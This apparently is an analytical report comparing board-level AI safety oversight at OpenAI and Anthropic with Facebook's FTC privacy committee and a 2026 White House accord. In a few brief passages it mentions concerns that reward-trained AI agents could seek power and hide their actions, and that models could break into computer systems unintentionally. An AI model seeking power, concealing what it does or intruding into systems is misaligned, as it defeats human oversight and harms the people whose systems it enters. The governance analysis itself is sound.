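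Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, but stressed that these were subjective estimates. He expected that AI systems might soon automate AI research, so that each improvement would speed up the next. He also worried that training agents to get as much reward as possible could lead them to seek power and hide what they were doing. He did not think the industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion.

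*OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (Raj) presented Christiano's statement as a director's dissent. The headline is a little stronger than the statement, in which Christiano wrote that joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. He was also encouraged by how seriously the other committee members and OpenAI's leaders took the risks. Still, a member who begins by publicly doubting that the company is on track seems unlikely to approve whatever Altman proposes.

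"As a Senior Technical Advisor", Christiano will recuse himself from anything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, according to the announcement. That is his government title, so the recusal appears to cover only his government work and leave him free to take part in all of the committee's business. It keeps an OpenAI director from helping the government evaluate OpenAI or its competitors, but the government also loses his help with evaluations, which he had worked on there.

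He would probably pass the New York Stock Exchange's employment test, since he left OpenAI well over three years ago. The OpenAI Foundation did not say whether he still owned any shares. A commenter on the web forum LessWrong, responding to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, doubted that he would stay independent, arguing that affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers, "including both Paul and myself", to behave with less integrity. Checking a director's employment and shareholdings would not reveal that kind of influence.

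### Shared directors and confidential work

Altman was still a director of the Foundation in early September 2026, when Not For Private Gain listed its ten directors. Nine of them, including Altman, also served on the Group's board. Kolter was the exception until Christiano joined. If nobody else joined or left in the meantime, and the committee's three other members from 2024 were still on it, the two boards and the committee then looked like this:

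| Director | Foundation board | Group board | Safety committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter | Yes | Observer | Chair |
| Paul Christiano | Yes | Observer | Member |
| Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman | Yes | Yes | Members |
| Sam Altman | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bret Taylor, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Adebayo Ogunlesi, David Vélez, Robin Vince | Yes | Yes | No |

The overlap weakens the Foundation's main threat, removing the Group's directors. If the Group defied the committee, nine of the eleven people deciding whether to remove its directors would be judging themselves or their colleagues. On the committee, the three members who also serve on the Group's board could outvote Kolter and Christiano.

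Altman also has a vote on the board that the committee belongs to, so he may have a say in who joins the committee. California required the Group, but not the Foundation, to have a nominating committee made up only of independent directors. Only Foundation directors are eligible for the safety committee.

Some directors have business reasons to want OpenAI to do well. Not For Private Gain says six of the ten directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. For example, Vélez and Vince run companies that buy OpenAI's products, and Taylor runs a firm that builds chatbots with its models. Of the six, only D'Angelo appears to be on the safety committee. His company, Quora, owns the chatbot platform Poe, which Not For Private Gain describes as a major OpenAI customer.

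Sharing directors has some advantages. People who serve on both boards hear about the Group's plans early, and a Foundation board of only outsiders might control a company it did not understand. The California Attorney General also obtained yearly training for shared directors on their duties to each board, but the Group's own chief compliance officer gives that training, together with outside lawyers. A director can also get the information without a second seat, as Kolter can through his right to attend the Group's meetings.

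When OpenAI reorganised, observers disagreed about how much the Foundation's control would matter. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, expected the committee to have a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), saying there was no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about two formal requests for delay weakened that argument. The requests are some evidence of influence, but without the details nobody can tell how much.

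Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the non-profit Encode, took a position between these two, telling O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Ten months later he signed the Not For Private Gain report, which found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the Group. Calvin is not neutral, since he campaigned over the restructuring and OpenAI had subpoenaed him in the Musk case, but OpenAI could easily answer the finding by naming any such staff. When a lawyer asked Taylor in court whether the non-profit had staff for AI safety research, he replied that the Group was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, so his answer is not an admission that the committee has no staff, but "grantmaking organization" is an odd description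 of a non-profit whose committee can halt the Group's releases.

OpenAI relies largely on Kolter, Christiano and the terms it agreed with the attorneys general to answer doubts about independence. The OpenAI Foundation argued that its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and described Christiano as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate. He probably is one, but outsiders cannot see what happens when he or Kolter challenges something. Christiano wrote that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

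Confidentiality makes sense before a model is released, because details of its weaknesses could help attackers and its launch date could help competitors. It makes less sense after release, when OpenAI could disclose any delay the committee had requested, how long it lasted and what changed as a result. OpenAI could also publish the contract that gives the committee its approval right, leaving out anything sensitive. Without such disclosures, the critics are right that the committee's independence is unproven, though they have not shown that it lacks independence.

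The Group must publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, and the first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to disclose when the committee had delayed a model and what the committee knew before the Hugging Face breach. The attorneys general's terms do not require the report to cover either. In November Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the company did not have to make much public.

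## Anthropic: the chief executive approves, a board committee reviews

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release that Altman has approved. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, gives no board committee that power in its safety policy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision together, and in most cases the board hears about it afterwards. Two outside directors now sit on a safety and risk committee, but the policy doesn't mention that committee.

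### Who writes, approves and receives a risk report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. The July version requires a risk report every three to six months, covering the models Anthropic has released and some used only internally. For each threat, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, the report must present the evidence on what the models can do, describe the safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

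Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. It also consults its own AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment".

The draft and the comments go to Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans to develop or release models can go ahead. They must then promptly send their decisions, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect most of its directors.

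Sending the internal comments is a useful protection. The invented chief executive who left out the failed trials would have had to pass on whatever his safety staff had written about them. Anthropic must also show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The board gets quarterly updates on such complaints, and at least one board member must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, who is himself a board member, though Anthropic's separate, more detailed policy on reporting breaches may cover this.

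The directors still learn of most decisions only after Amodei and the officer have made them. Anthropic also doesn't write a separate risk report for each new model. If it releases a model between reports that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks, but the policy doesn't require it to send that analysis to the board first.

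### Who else can stop a release

Amodei and the officer can approve a risk report alone unless the decision to go ahead depends heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. In that case, the board and the Trust must both approve it as well. For example, if a competitor already sells a model that gives hackers a lot of help, Anthropic might concede that its own model is dangerous too but argue that releasing it would add little to the existing danger.

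The Trust and the board can therefore each block such a report, but this power depends on the argument management uses. Amodei and the officer need permission if they admit that a model isn't safe enough in itself and point to competitors, but not if they conclude that it is safe enough. An overconfident assessment therefore gets less scrutiny from the directors than a frank assessment of the same model. The policy also doesn't say who decides whether the argument about competitors played a "major role".

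These assessments involve a good deal of judgement. In February 2026 the company determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Outside the special case, the Responsible Scaling Officer is the only other person whose approval the policy requires. On paper the officer can refuse, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot do. But the policy does not specify what happens if the officer and Amodei disagree, and because the officer works for the company Amodei runs, holding up a major release alone would take some courage.

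The board could also use its general power over management to dismiss Amodei or order him to stop a release, but only if it learned of the problem in time. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" for management to defer to the board on such decisions.

Since April 2026 the Trust has had the right to request an outside review of all or part of a risk report, and to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with anyone there. They see almost everything in the report, and can publish their disagreements as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

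The reviewers cannot block anything, however. Anthropic must send them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days of receipt, by which time a model could have been on sale for a month. If nobody asks for a review, the policy requires one only when the public version omits important information and the report covers a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it would come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research institute, calls this "a very high bar".

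Amodei and the officer propose changes to the policy itself, and the board decides whether to approve them after consulting the Trust. The directors therefore have more say over the policy than over most of the decisions management makes under it.

### Two outside directors on the safety and risk committee

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its initial public offering on 26 October 2026. The filing revealed that the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Neither works for Anthropic. Narasimhan is chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Liddell was White House deputy chief of staff during Donald Trump's first term, and before that chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, as Anthropic noted when he joined the board.

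Reuters named the members but did not describe the committee's remit or powers. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* refers only to the board as a whole. It is therefore unclear whether Narasimhan and Liddell can veto a release or only receive briefings, and whether they can question safety staff without executives present or hire their own experts.

The voting rule would also matter on a committee of only two members. Under Delaware's default rule, both would have to attend and agree before the committee could act. Either member could therefore block a release that needed the committee's approval, or block a delay if the committee had to vote for one.

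Narasimhan knows an industry in which companies must persuade an outside regulator that a product is safe before they sell it, which is good preparation for the job. Liddell knows how large companies and governments make decisions. But unlike Kolter and Christiano at OpenAI, neither has made his career in AI research, so both will probably depend heavily on specialists, most of whom work for Amodei for now, to tell them whether a test was any good.

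Amodei is not on the committee. Like the invented chief executive who approved the release on Monday and faced the committee on Thursday, he faces review only after approving a release, unless the board has given Narasimhan and Liddell the right to intervene earlier.

### The Amodeis and the Trust on the board

Amodei has other connections to the people who oversee him. He is a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president and chairs the board. She also sits on the nominating committee. The seven directors, as Anthropic listed them when Narasimhan joined, hold these positions:

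| Director | Position | Who elects the director |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | Stockholders, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders |
| Daniela Amodei | President, chair of the board, nominating committee | The same |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investor | The same |
| Reed Hastings | Lead independent director | The Trust |
| Jay Kreps | Outside director | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Safety and risk committee | The Trust |
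| Vas Narasimhan | Safety and risk committee | The Trust |

Part of the last column is inferred by elimination. The Trust's chair, Buddy Shah, said in a statement published by Anthropic that the Trust appointed Hastings and Kreps. Narasimhan's arrival gave the Trust's appointees a majority on the board, so he and Liddell are almost certainly the other two.

In 2024, a critic described the board as two executives, an investor and one other person. On a board of four, a motion needs three votes if everyone attends, so the Amodeis together could have blocked any proposal to stop a release or replace the chief executive. Now the Trust's four appointees can outvote the Amodeis and Razavi.

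The four directors who make up the Trust's majority can stop a release only if they all attend and agree. Suppose Narasimhan and Liddell conclude that a model Amodei has approved is unsafe, but the Amodeis and Razavi want to go ahead. The two committee members then need the votes of both Hastings and Kreps. If management persuades Kreps, they lose four to three. If he misses the meeting, the vote is tied and the release goes ahead. The Trust has no votes to spare in a close case, when sensible directors are most likely to disagree.

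The Trust could then replace Kreps, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives it general authority to elect and remove the directors who hold its four seats. But the trustees would have to decide that one vote justified removing a director, and find a replacement, while the model was already in use. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they also have no direct power to dismiss Amodei, which is a decision for the board. The Trust's influence works best over several years, through choosing directors who will ask hard questions.

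Its independence from management therefore depends on who the trustees are. Unlike the Amodeis and any outside director who owns shares, the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they would not lose money from a delay. But the founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence, and he called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

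Another concern is whether the trustees have enough expertise in AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Shah comes from global health, and two founding trustees who have since left, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, ran charitable organisations. Anthropic says it intends to have trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. If Mowshowitz is right, the trustees may be good at choosing directors but less good at judging a technical risk report that needs their approval. The right to call in outside reviewers helps with this.

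Mowshowitz also read the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders receive a special class of stock with votes on certain limited matters. Anthropic's staff might side with the trustees in a dispute about safety, but the 2023 revolt at OpenAI showed how strongly employees can back a chief executive whom the board has tried to remove.

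### Why the president can help nominate directors

The Nasdaq stock exchange normally requires listed companies to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is exempt because it is a controlled company, a status KSL attributes to the Trust's power over the board. That power was meant to check management, but the resulting exemption allows the chief executive's sister to sit on the committee that proposes directors.

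Her seat probably matters less for board elections than it would at most companies, because the Trust appoints four directors and the founders already have a majority of the votes for the other three. She may have more influence if the committee suggests candidates to the Trust, or recommends which directors should serve on the safety and risk committee, as nominating committees often do. Researchers who study audit committees have long worried about executives who help choose their own overseers. Anthropic could remove this worry by giving her seat to one of the Trust's four appointees.

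### The case for founder control

Anthropic's seven founders, who left OpenAI in 2020, hold their 50.1 per cent of general votes through a company called Founder LLC. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the prospectus describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns investors that the structure may lead to decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests. Founders who cannot lose a shareholder vote can delay a profitable model without the risk that investors who want faster growth will elect directors to push for it.

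The arrangement also spreads power among the founders. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each continuing founder has one vote in deciding how Founder LLC uses its majority. While all seven remain, Amodei therefore needs at least three of the others to vote with him. The Straits Times contrasts this with SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds the power himself. But the founders are not an outside check on Amodei, though they may argue with him freely, because they have worked closely together for years and those with jobs at Anthropic work in a company he runs.

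Once most of Anthropic's founders have left and their special stock has disappeared, its directors will serve staggered three-year terms. Companies once commonly used this structure to make hostile takeovers harder, and Anthropic has some reason to want that protection because it has long worried about AI falling into the hands of authoritarians or criminals. But staggered terms also make the board slower to change, and most large American companies now elect all their directors every year.

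Protection from investors helps safety only if the investors are the ones pushing for speed. Shareholder activists at Meta tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times. If investors at Anthropic had wanted more caution than the founders did, the same 50.1 per cent would have let the founders ignore them.

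The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Amodei held about 245 million shares at the end of September, including certain stock options. At the closing price on 30 November, that many shares would be worth roughly $26 billion, and a 5 per cent fall in the price would reduce their value by about $1.3 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which reduces his personal interest in the share price but leaves it very large.

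Amodei has since shown that he will accept some delay. On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, he announced that the company would postpone the initial training of its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that he wanted time to strengthen security and bring the model's behaviour closer to human intentions, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. The company would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

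Amodei's decision to slow down counts in favour of founder control, because he could make it without fearing that new shareholders would vote him out. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not otherwise slow down unless the rest of the industry did. The shares in fact rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though other news may have moved them.

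Neither news report mentions any part played by the board, its safety and risk committee or the Trust, which are supposed to check Amodei. WPXI reported that the delay would last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Under the company's policy, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer would most likely make that judgement.

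## Independent committees demanded from outside: Facebook in 2019, six AI companies in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic set up their safety committees themselves, although two attorneys general later made some of OpenAI's arrangements a condition of its reorganisation. The US federal government has twice pressed technology companies to have independent board committees. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, made Facebook accept a privacy committee as part of a legal settlement. In September 2026 the White House got six AI companies to promise that each would have a committee on AI safety. The Facebook order contains detailed rules on who can join the committee and who can remove its members, while the 2026 accord deals with its committees in one sentence.

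### Facebook's second privacy order

A 2012 FTC order barred Facebook (now Meta) from misleading users about who could see their data and required an outside assessor to check its privacy practices every two years. In March 2018, news reports revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. The FTC investigated and accused Facebook of breaking the 2012 order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, without admitting or denying the allegations, under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019). It also accepted a new privacy order, which the FTC issued in April 2020 after a court approved the settlement.

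Three of the five commissioners supported the deal and two opposed it, including Chopra (2019) in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*. He pointed out that the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had been assessing Facebook's privacy practices as an independent third party while the company was breaking the first order. He also asked where the board's audit committee had been.

### Choosing and removing the members

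The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) allows only independent directors to sit on Facebook's privacy committee. This excludes executives and employees, so Mark Zuckerberg cannot join while he is chief executive. It also excludes anyone whose relationships would, in the opinion of the board's nominating committee, interfere with independent judgement.

That second part is much looser than the New York Stock Exchange's test, which makes former employees wait three years and limits payments. Under the order alone, an executive who left Facebook last month could join if the nominating committee saw no problem. The nominating committee's members must also be independent directors, so they judge their own independence too.

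The order also requires members to be able to understand compliance programmes and privacy policies, and to have any other relevant experience reasonably necessary for the job. The nominating committee also judges whether they meet this requirement. The standard is modest, but it should exclude a director who has no ties to the company and cannot follow what its engineers say.

Facebook's board cannot nominate a director, or put one on the privacy committee, without the nominating committee's recommendation. Stock exchanges normally require something similar but exempt controlled companies, as Anthropic's case showed. Facebook was a controlled company because Zuckerberg held shares with extra votes. Chopra put Zuckerberg's share of the total vote at nearly 60 per cent.

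With that many votes, Zuckerberg could also have punished a member who opposed him. If a director on the privacy committee refused to let Facebook dismiss an assessor who had criticised it, Zuckerberg could remove her from the board by himself, provided that removal took only a simple majority of shareholder votes. The other members would know this, which might be enough to deter them from opposing him.

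The order therefore made Facebook change its certificate of incorporation, the document that sets out its basic rules. Shareholders now need two-thirds of all votes to remove a director for her good-faith work on the committee, even if they use another reason as a pretext. If Zuckerberg held exactly 60 per cent of the votes, he would need another 6.7 per cent, or about a sixth of everyone else's votes. Shareholders who did not vote would count against him, because the threshold is a share of all outstanding votes.

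The FTC's announcement, as quoted in Open MIC's *Regulator Fines Facebook $5 Billion, Forces Board Oversight on Privacy*, described this rule as requiring a supermajority of Facebook's board, but the order itself refers to shareholders' votes. Separately, the board can remove a member from the committee while she remains a director, but only if the nominating committee recommends it.

The order protects a director who angers Zuckerberg for the rest of her term, but it does much less for one who hopes to serve another. The two-thirds rule applies to removal in mid-term, which Chopra called highly unusual. At the next election, Zuckerberg can vote against a director and against the members of the nominating committee who recommended her. Chopra concluded that Zuckerberg could "essentially pick" the people who would choose his overseers.

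Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019) defended the settlement in *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons*. The three commissioners thought it unrealistic to expect a court to take away Zuckerberg's job or much of his voting power. They also doubted that a court would have ordered any changes to the board, because the FTC could not show that Facebook's existing structure was illegal. If they were right, rejecting the settlement's imperfect committee would probably have left Facebook without one.

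### What the committee hears and what Zuckerberg signs

Facebook's management must brief the committee every quarter on the privacy programme, compliance with the order and any serious new risks, and review the whole programme with it once a year. If the committee heard only from management, it could miss whatever management left out, just as the directors of the invented company did when their chief executive left out the failed trials.

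The order gives the committee members a second source of information, an outside assessor. They must meet the assessor at least quarterly, with part of each meeting held without management. Every two years they must also discuss the assessor's full report, including any "problems or difficulties with management". The assessor cannot base its findings mainly on what Facebook's managers claim. Facebook chooses the assessor, but the committee and the FTC must approve the choice, and Facebook can remove the assessor only if a majority of the committee votes for it.

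Facebook also needs the committee's approval to appoint the officers who coordinate its privacy programme, and a majority vote of the committee to remove them. This makes it safer for those officers to report something Zuckerberg would rather not hear, although he still runs the company.

However, the order requires the privacy officers to send their most detailed regular report to Zuckerberg and the assessor, but does not require them to share it with the committee. This quarterly report describes the risks of new products and includes records of the company's privacy decisions. The committee therefore depends on management and the assessor to choose what to raise.

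Zuckerberg cannot vote on the committee, but every quarter he must certify to the FTC in writing that the privacy programme meets the order's requirements in all material respects, and that Facebook has fixed or disclosed every serious breach it knows of. A yearly certificate covers the entire order. The privacy officers must sign as well. According to Simons and colleagues, a false certificate could expose Zuckerberg to civil and criminal penalties.

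When signing the certificates, Zuckerberg can rely on his own knowledge, written assurances from staff and his reading of certain reports. He would therefore have a good defence if his staff had misled him, but he could not easily claim ignorance of a risk described in a summary he was supposed to read. Chopra welcomed the certificates but thought them limited, because Zuckerberg only has to confirm that the company has followed the required procedures, so a chief executive could sign one truthfully while approving a product that was bad for users' privacy.

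### A privacy committee without a veto

Chopra's other main complaint was that the committee would be "largely powerless" even if its members were truly independent. He cited Facebook's plan at the time to integrate Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram to show how little the order would restrain the company.

Facebook would first have to review the privacy risks of integration. Its staff would write down what data the services would share, how the company would tell users, and which safeguards it had considered and rejected. The privacy officers would summarise this for Zuckerberg and the assessor. The assessor could take any objections to the committee in private, and the committee could question management about them. Facebook could then go ahead without asking users for consent, though it would have to describe any consent procedures it had.

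Chopra compared this to telling carmakers to list the pros and cons of seat belts and then decide for themselves whether to install them. The comparison is a little unfair, since the order did contain some firm rules, such as a ban on targeting advertisements with phone numbers that people had given Facebook for account security. But he was right about the committee, which has no vote on products. The FTC said in a fact sheet that the committee would "review all material privacy issues and decisions", which is a weaker power than approving them.

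Simons and colleagues went further, writing that the order would "extinguish the ability of Mr. Zuckerberg to make privacy decisions unilaterally". That seems too strong, because the order does not require anyone else to agree with him before a product goes out. It does force him to involve other people and leave a record, and it makes it harder for him to dismiss those who object.

The directors' legal duties also limit the committee. Chopra noted that its members owe their duty to shareholders, and the order expressly leaves directors' duties unchanged. A member who believed integration would harm users but raise profits had no clear obligation to oppose it. The terms OpenAI later accepted address this by requiring directors to consider only the company's mission on matters of safety.

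Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the other dissenter, wanted the FTC to sue both Facebook and Zuckerberg. MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine, we should have taken Facebook to court* reported that she did not expect the settlement to deter the company from breaking the law again. She also objected to the lack of public transparency, because the FTC would learn more about Facebook's practices but users would not. The work of OpenAI's committee is similarly hard for outsiders to see.

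In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had not fully complied with the 2020 order, and proposed to tighten it. One proposal would have barred Meta from launching new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme complied with the order and had no material gaps. Chopra had found that the power to stop a launch was missing, and this proposal would have given it to the assessor rather than the committee of directors. Meta disputed the allegations and went to court to block the proceeding. Three years after the order, the FTC no longer thought its safeguards were enough, though the allegations alone do not show that the committee failed.

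### The accord's four commitments

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were the chief executives of Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). By signing, Zuckerberg, whose company is still under the FTC's order, promised a second independent committee. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

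The accord asks each company for four layers of control. The company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator should then make its own assessment. An independent committee of the board should oversee the work.

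The first layer covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems without anyone intending it. It therefore applies to incidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but The National Law Review explains that it imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Crowell & Moring's legal briefing, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), contrasted the accord with Trump's June order, which set up a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release.

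The promise may still have some legal effect. In its first case against Facebook, the FTC accused the company of deceiving users about privacy. A company that advertised an independent safety committee but never set one up might face a similar accusation. Such a case would only punish the false claim, not force the company to have a good committee.

### An "independent committee" with no definition

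Under the accord, each company is to "designate an independent committee of the board of directors", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The committee is to oversee the teams that operate the controls, receive reports from those teams and from internal and external auditors, and "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

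This wording neither defines "independent" nor expressly excludes executives. The ordinary meaning of "independent" probably rules out a serving chief executive, and a company that appointed one would look foolish. Most members of OpenAI's May 2024 committee worked for the company, so it would be hard to describe as independent. But a company could appoint an old friend of the chief executive, a major customer, or a recently retired executive and still claim to have kept its promise.

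The accord doesn't require the members to know anything about AI, and it doesn't specify who chooses them or who can remove them. A director who controls the company's votes can therefore replace a critical member as easily as Zuckerberg could have before the FTC's order.

The accord's provisions on information are better than they first appear. The committee is supposed to receive reports from the teams that run the controls as well as from the auditors, so staff could tell the directors about failed tests that the chief executive had left out. But the accord does not require meetings without executives present or set a schedule for the reports, and management could edit what the teams send and still comply.

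The outside auditor may also depend on management. The National Law Review notes that the accord sets no standards for auditors' independence or qualifications and does not require companies to publish audit results. Facebook's assessor needed approval from both the committee and the FTC. Under the accord, a chief executive could choose the auditor, negotiate the fee and decide which systems the auditor may examine.

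The committee's power is harder to judge. Directors who must "ensure" that the company fixes a problem presumably need some authority over management, and Delaware law would allow a board to give them plenty. But as The National Law Review points out, the accord doesn't prescribe what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. The accord also doesn't mention stopping a release or set a deadline for fixes. The invented chief executive could release his product on Monday, finish the repair six weeks later and argue that the company had remedied the issue.

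One reason to leave so much open is that the six companies have very different boards, and a definition written for one might not suit OpenAI's non-profit parent or the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors. The National Law Review also argues that rules about who checks whom may last longer than technical rules, because the technology changes quickly. That is a good reason to leave test methods out of the accord, but a less convincing one for omitting a definition of independence. Independence has little to do with technology, and the FTC defined it for Facebook in a single sentence.

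The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, it would have to settle most of these questions.

### The dates set in December

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories to set deadlines, CNA (2026) reported, citing a White House statement. SpaceX took part for xAI. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they would put their internal controls in place. They also committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

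The language about the board committees was more cautious. Each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by 31 January, 124 days after the signing. This commits the companies only to aim for one meeting by that date. Facebook had a similar period, 120 days after the FTC entered its order, but it was required to create its privacy committee and adopt a charter with the required powers and duties in that time.

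That meeting also has a narrower purpose than the accord might suggest. In September the companies promised a committee that would make sure problems were fixed, but the meeting the White House described in December was to review each company's "compliance with the Accord". A committee could do that by confirming that the company has a team, an auditor and some written controls, without asking whether a particular model is safe. Chopra made much the same complaint about Facebook's committee. He thought its only clear power was to ensure that the company had completed its paperwork.

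The order of the deadlines could also cause trouble, because the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the committees meet. Some committees may first hear of the auditor after management has signed the contract. A company could avoid this by having its independent directors approve the choice, as Facebook had to.

| | Facebook's privacy order | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
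| Binding force | Legally binding for at least 20 years, with court penalties for breaches | Voluntary, with no penalties |
| Definition of independence | No executives or employees; no relationship that the nominating committee thinks would interfere with judgement | None |
| Selection | Board appoints members recommended by an independent nominating committee | Each company decides |
| Removal | Two-thirds of shareholder votes to remove a director for committee work; nominating committee must recommend removal from the committee alone | No protection |
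| Access to information | Quarterly briefings from management and quarterly meetings with the assessor, partly in private | Reports from control teams and auditors, with no set schedule |
| Power to stop | None over products; can block the removal of privacy officers or the assessor | None stated; must "ensure" that problems are fixed |

The Facebook order is stronger than the accord in most respects, but neither gives directors a clear right to halt a product. OpenAI's committee has that right under the company's terms with California and Delaware. The accord would let OpenAI keep that arrangement but would not require Google or Meta to match it.

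### Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia

CNA's report of the December meeting does not name any company's committee or its members. At Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia, the important questions will be whether the chief executive sits on the committee, who chose the other members and whether the committee can delay a release.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote in April 2025 that its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, co-chaired a Responsibility and Safety Council, and that one of its founders, Shane Legg, led a separate council on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Both are management committees, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. They could help Google keep its promise to have an internal team, but they cannot serve as an independent board committee because executives lead them.

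Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, so its committee will probably have fewer advanced models to examine than the others. Independence is harder to secure at SpaceX because Elon Musk controls the votes. An outside director there could face the same pressure as one at Facebook before 2020, and the accord has no protection like the two-thirds rule.

Meta could have its existing privacy committee oversee AI safety too. The members would already meet the FTC's definition of independence, Zuckerberg could not join them, and they would have experience questioning an outside assessor in private. But the two-thirds rule protects them from removal only over the duties set out in the FTC's order. If they objected to an AI model for a reason unrelated to privacy, such as the risk that it might help someone build a weapon, the rule would apparently not stop Zuckerberg from using his votes to remove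 them.

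## Audit committees: what happened when executives were barred

The White House accord lets each AI company decide what makes a committee "independent". For audit committees, which check company accounts, Congress set the definition in 2002 and excluded all executives. Accounting researchers have compared hundreds of companies to test whether this kind of independence makes accounts more reliable, so there is far more evidence on audit committees than on AI safety committees. That evidence supports the rule less firmly than one might expect, partly because very few chief executives sat on audit committees even before Congress acted.

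### Checking the chief executive's estimates

An audit committee monitors a company's financial statements, internal controls and outside auditor, according to the *Audit Committee Guide 2023* (2023). At many companies it also oversees other risks. Managers draw up the accounts, the auditor examines them, and the committee questions both the managers and the auditor.

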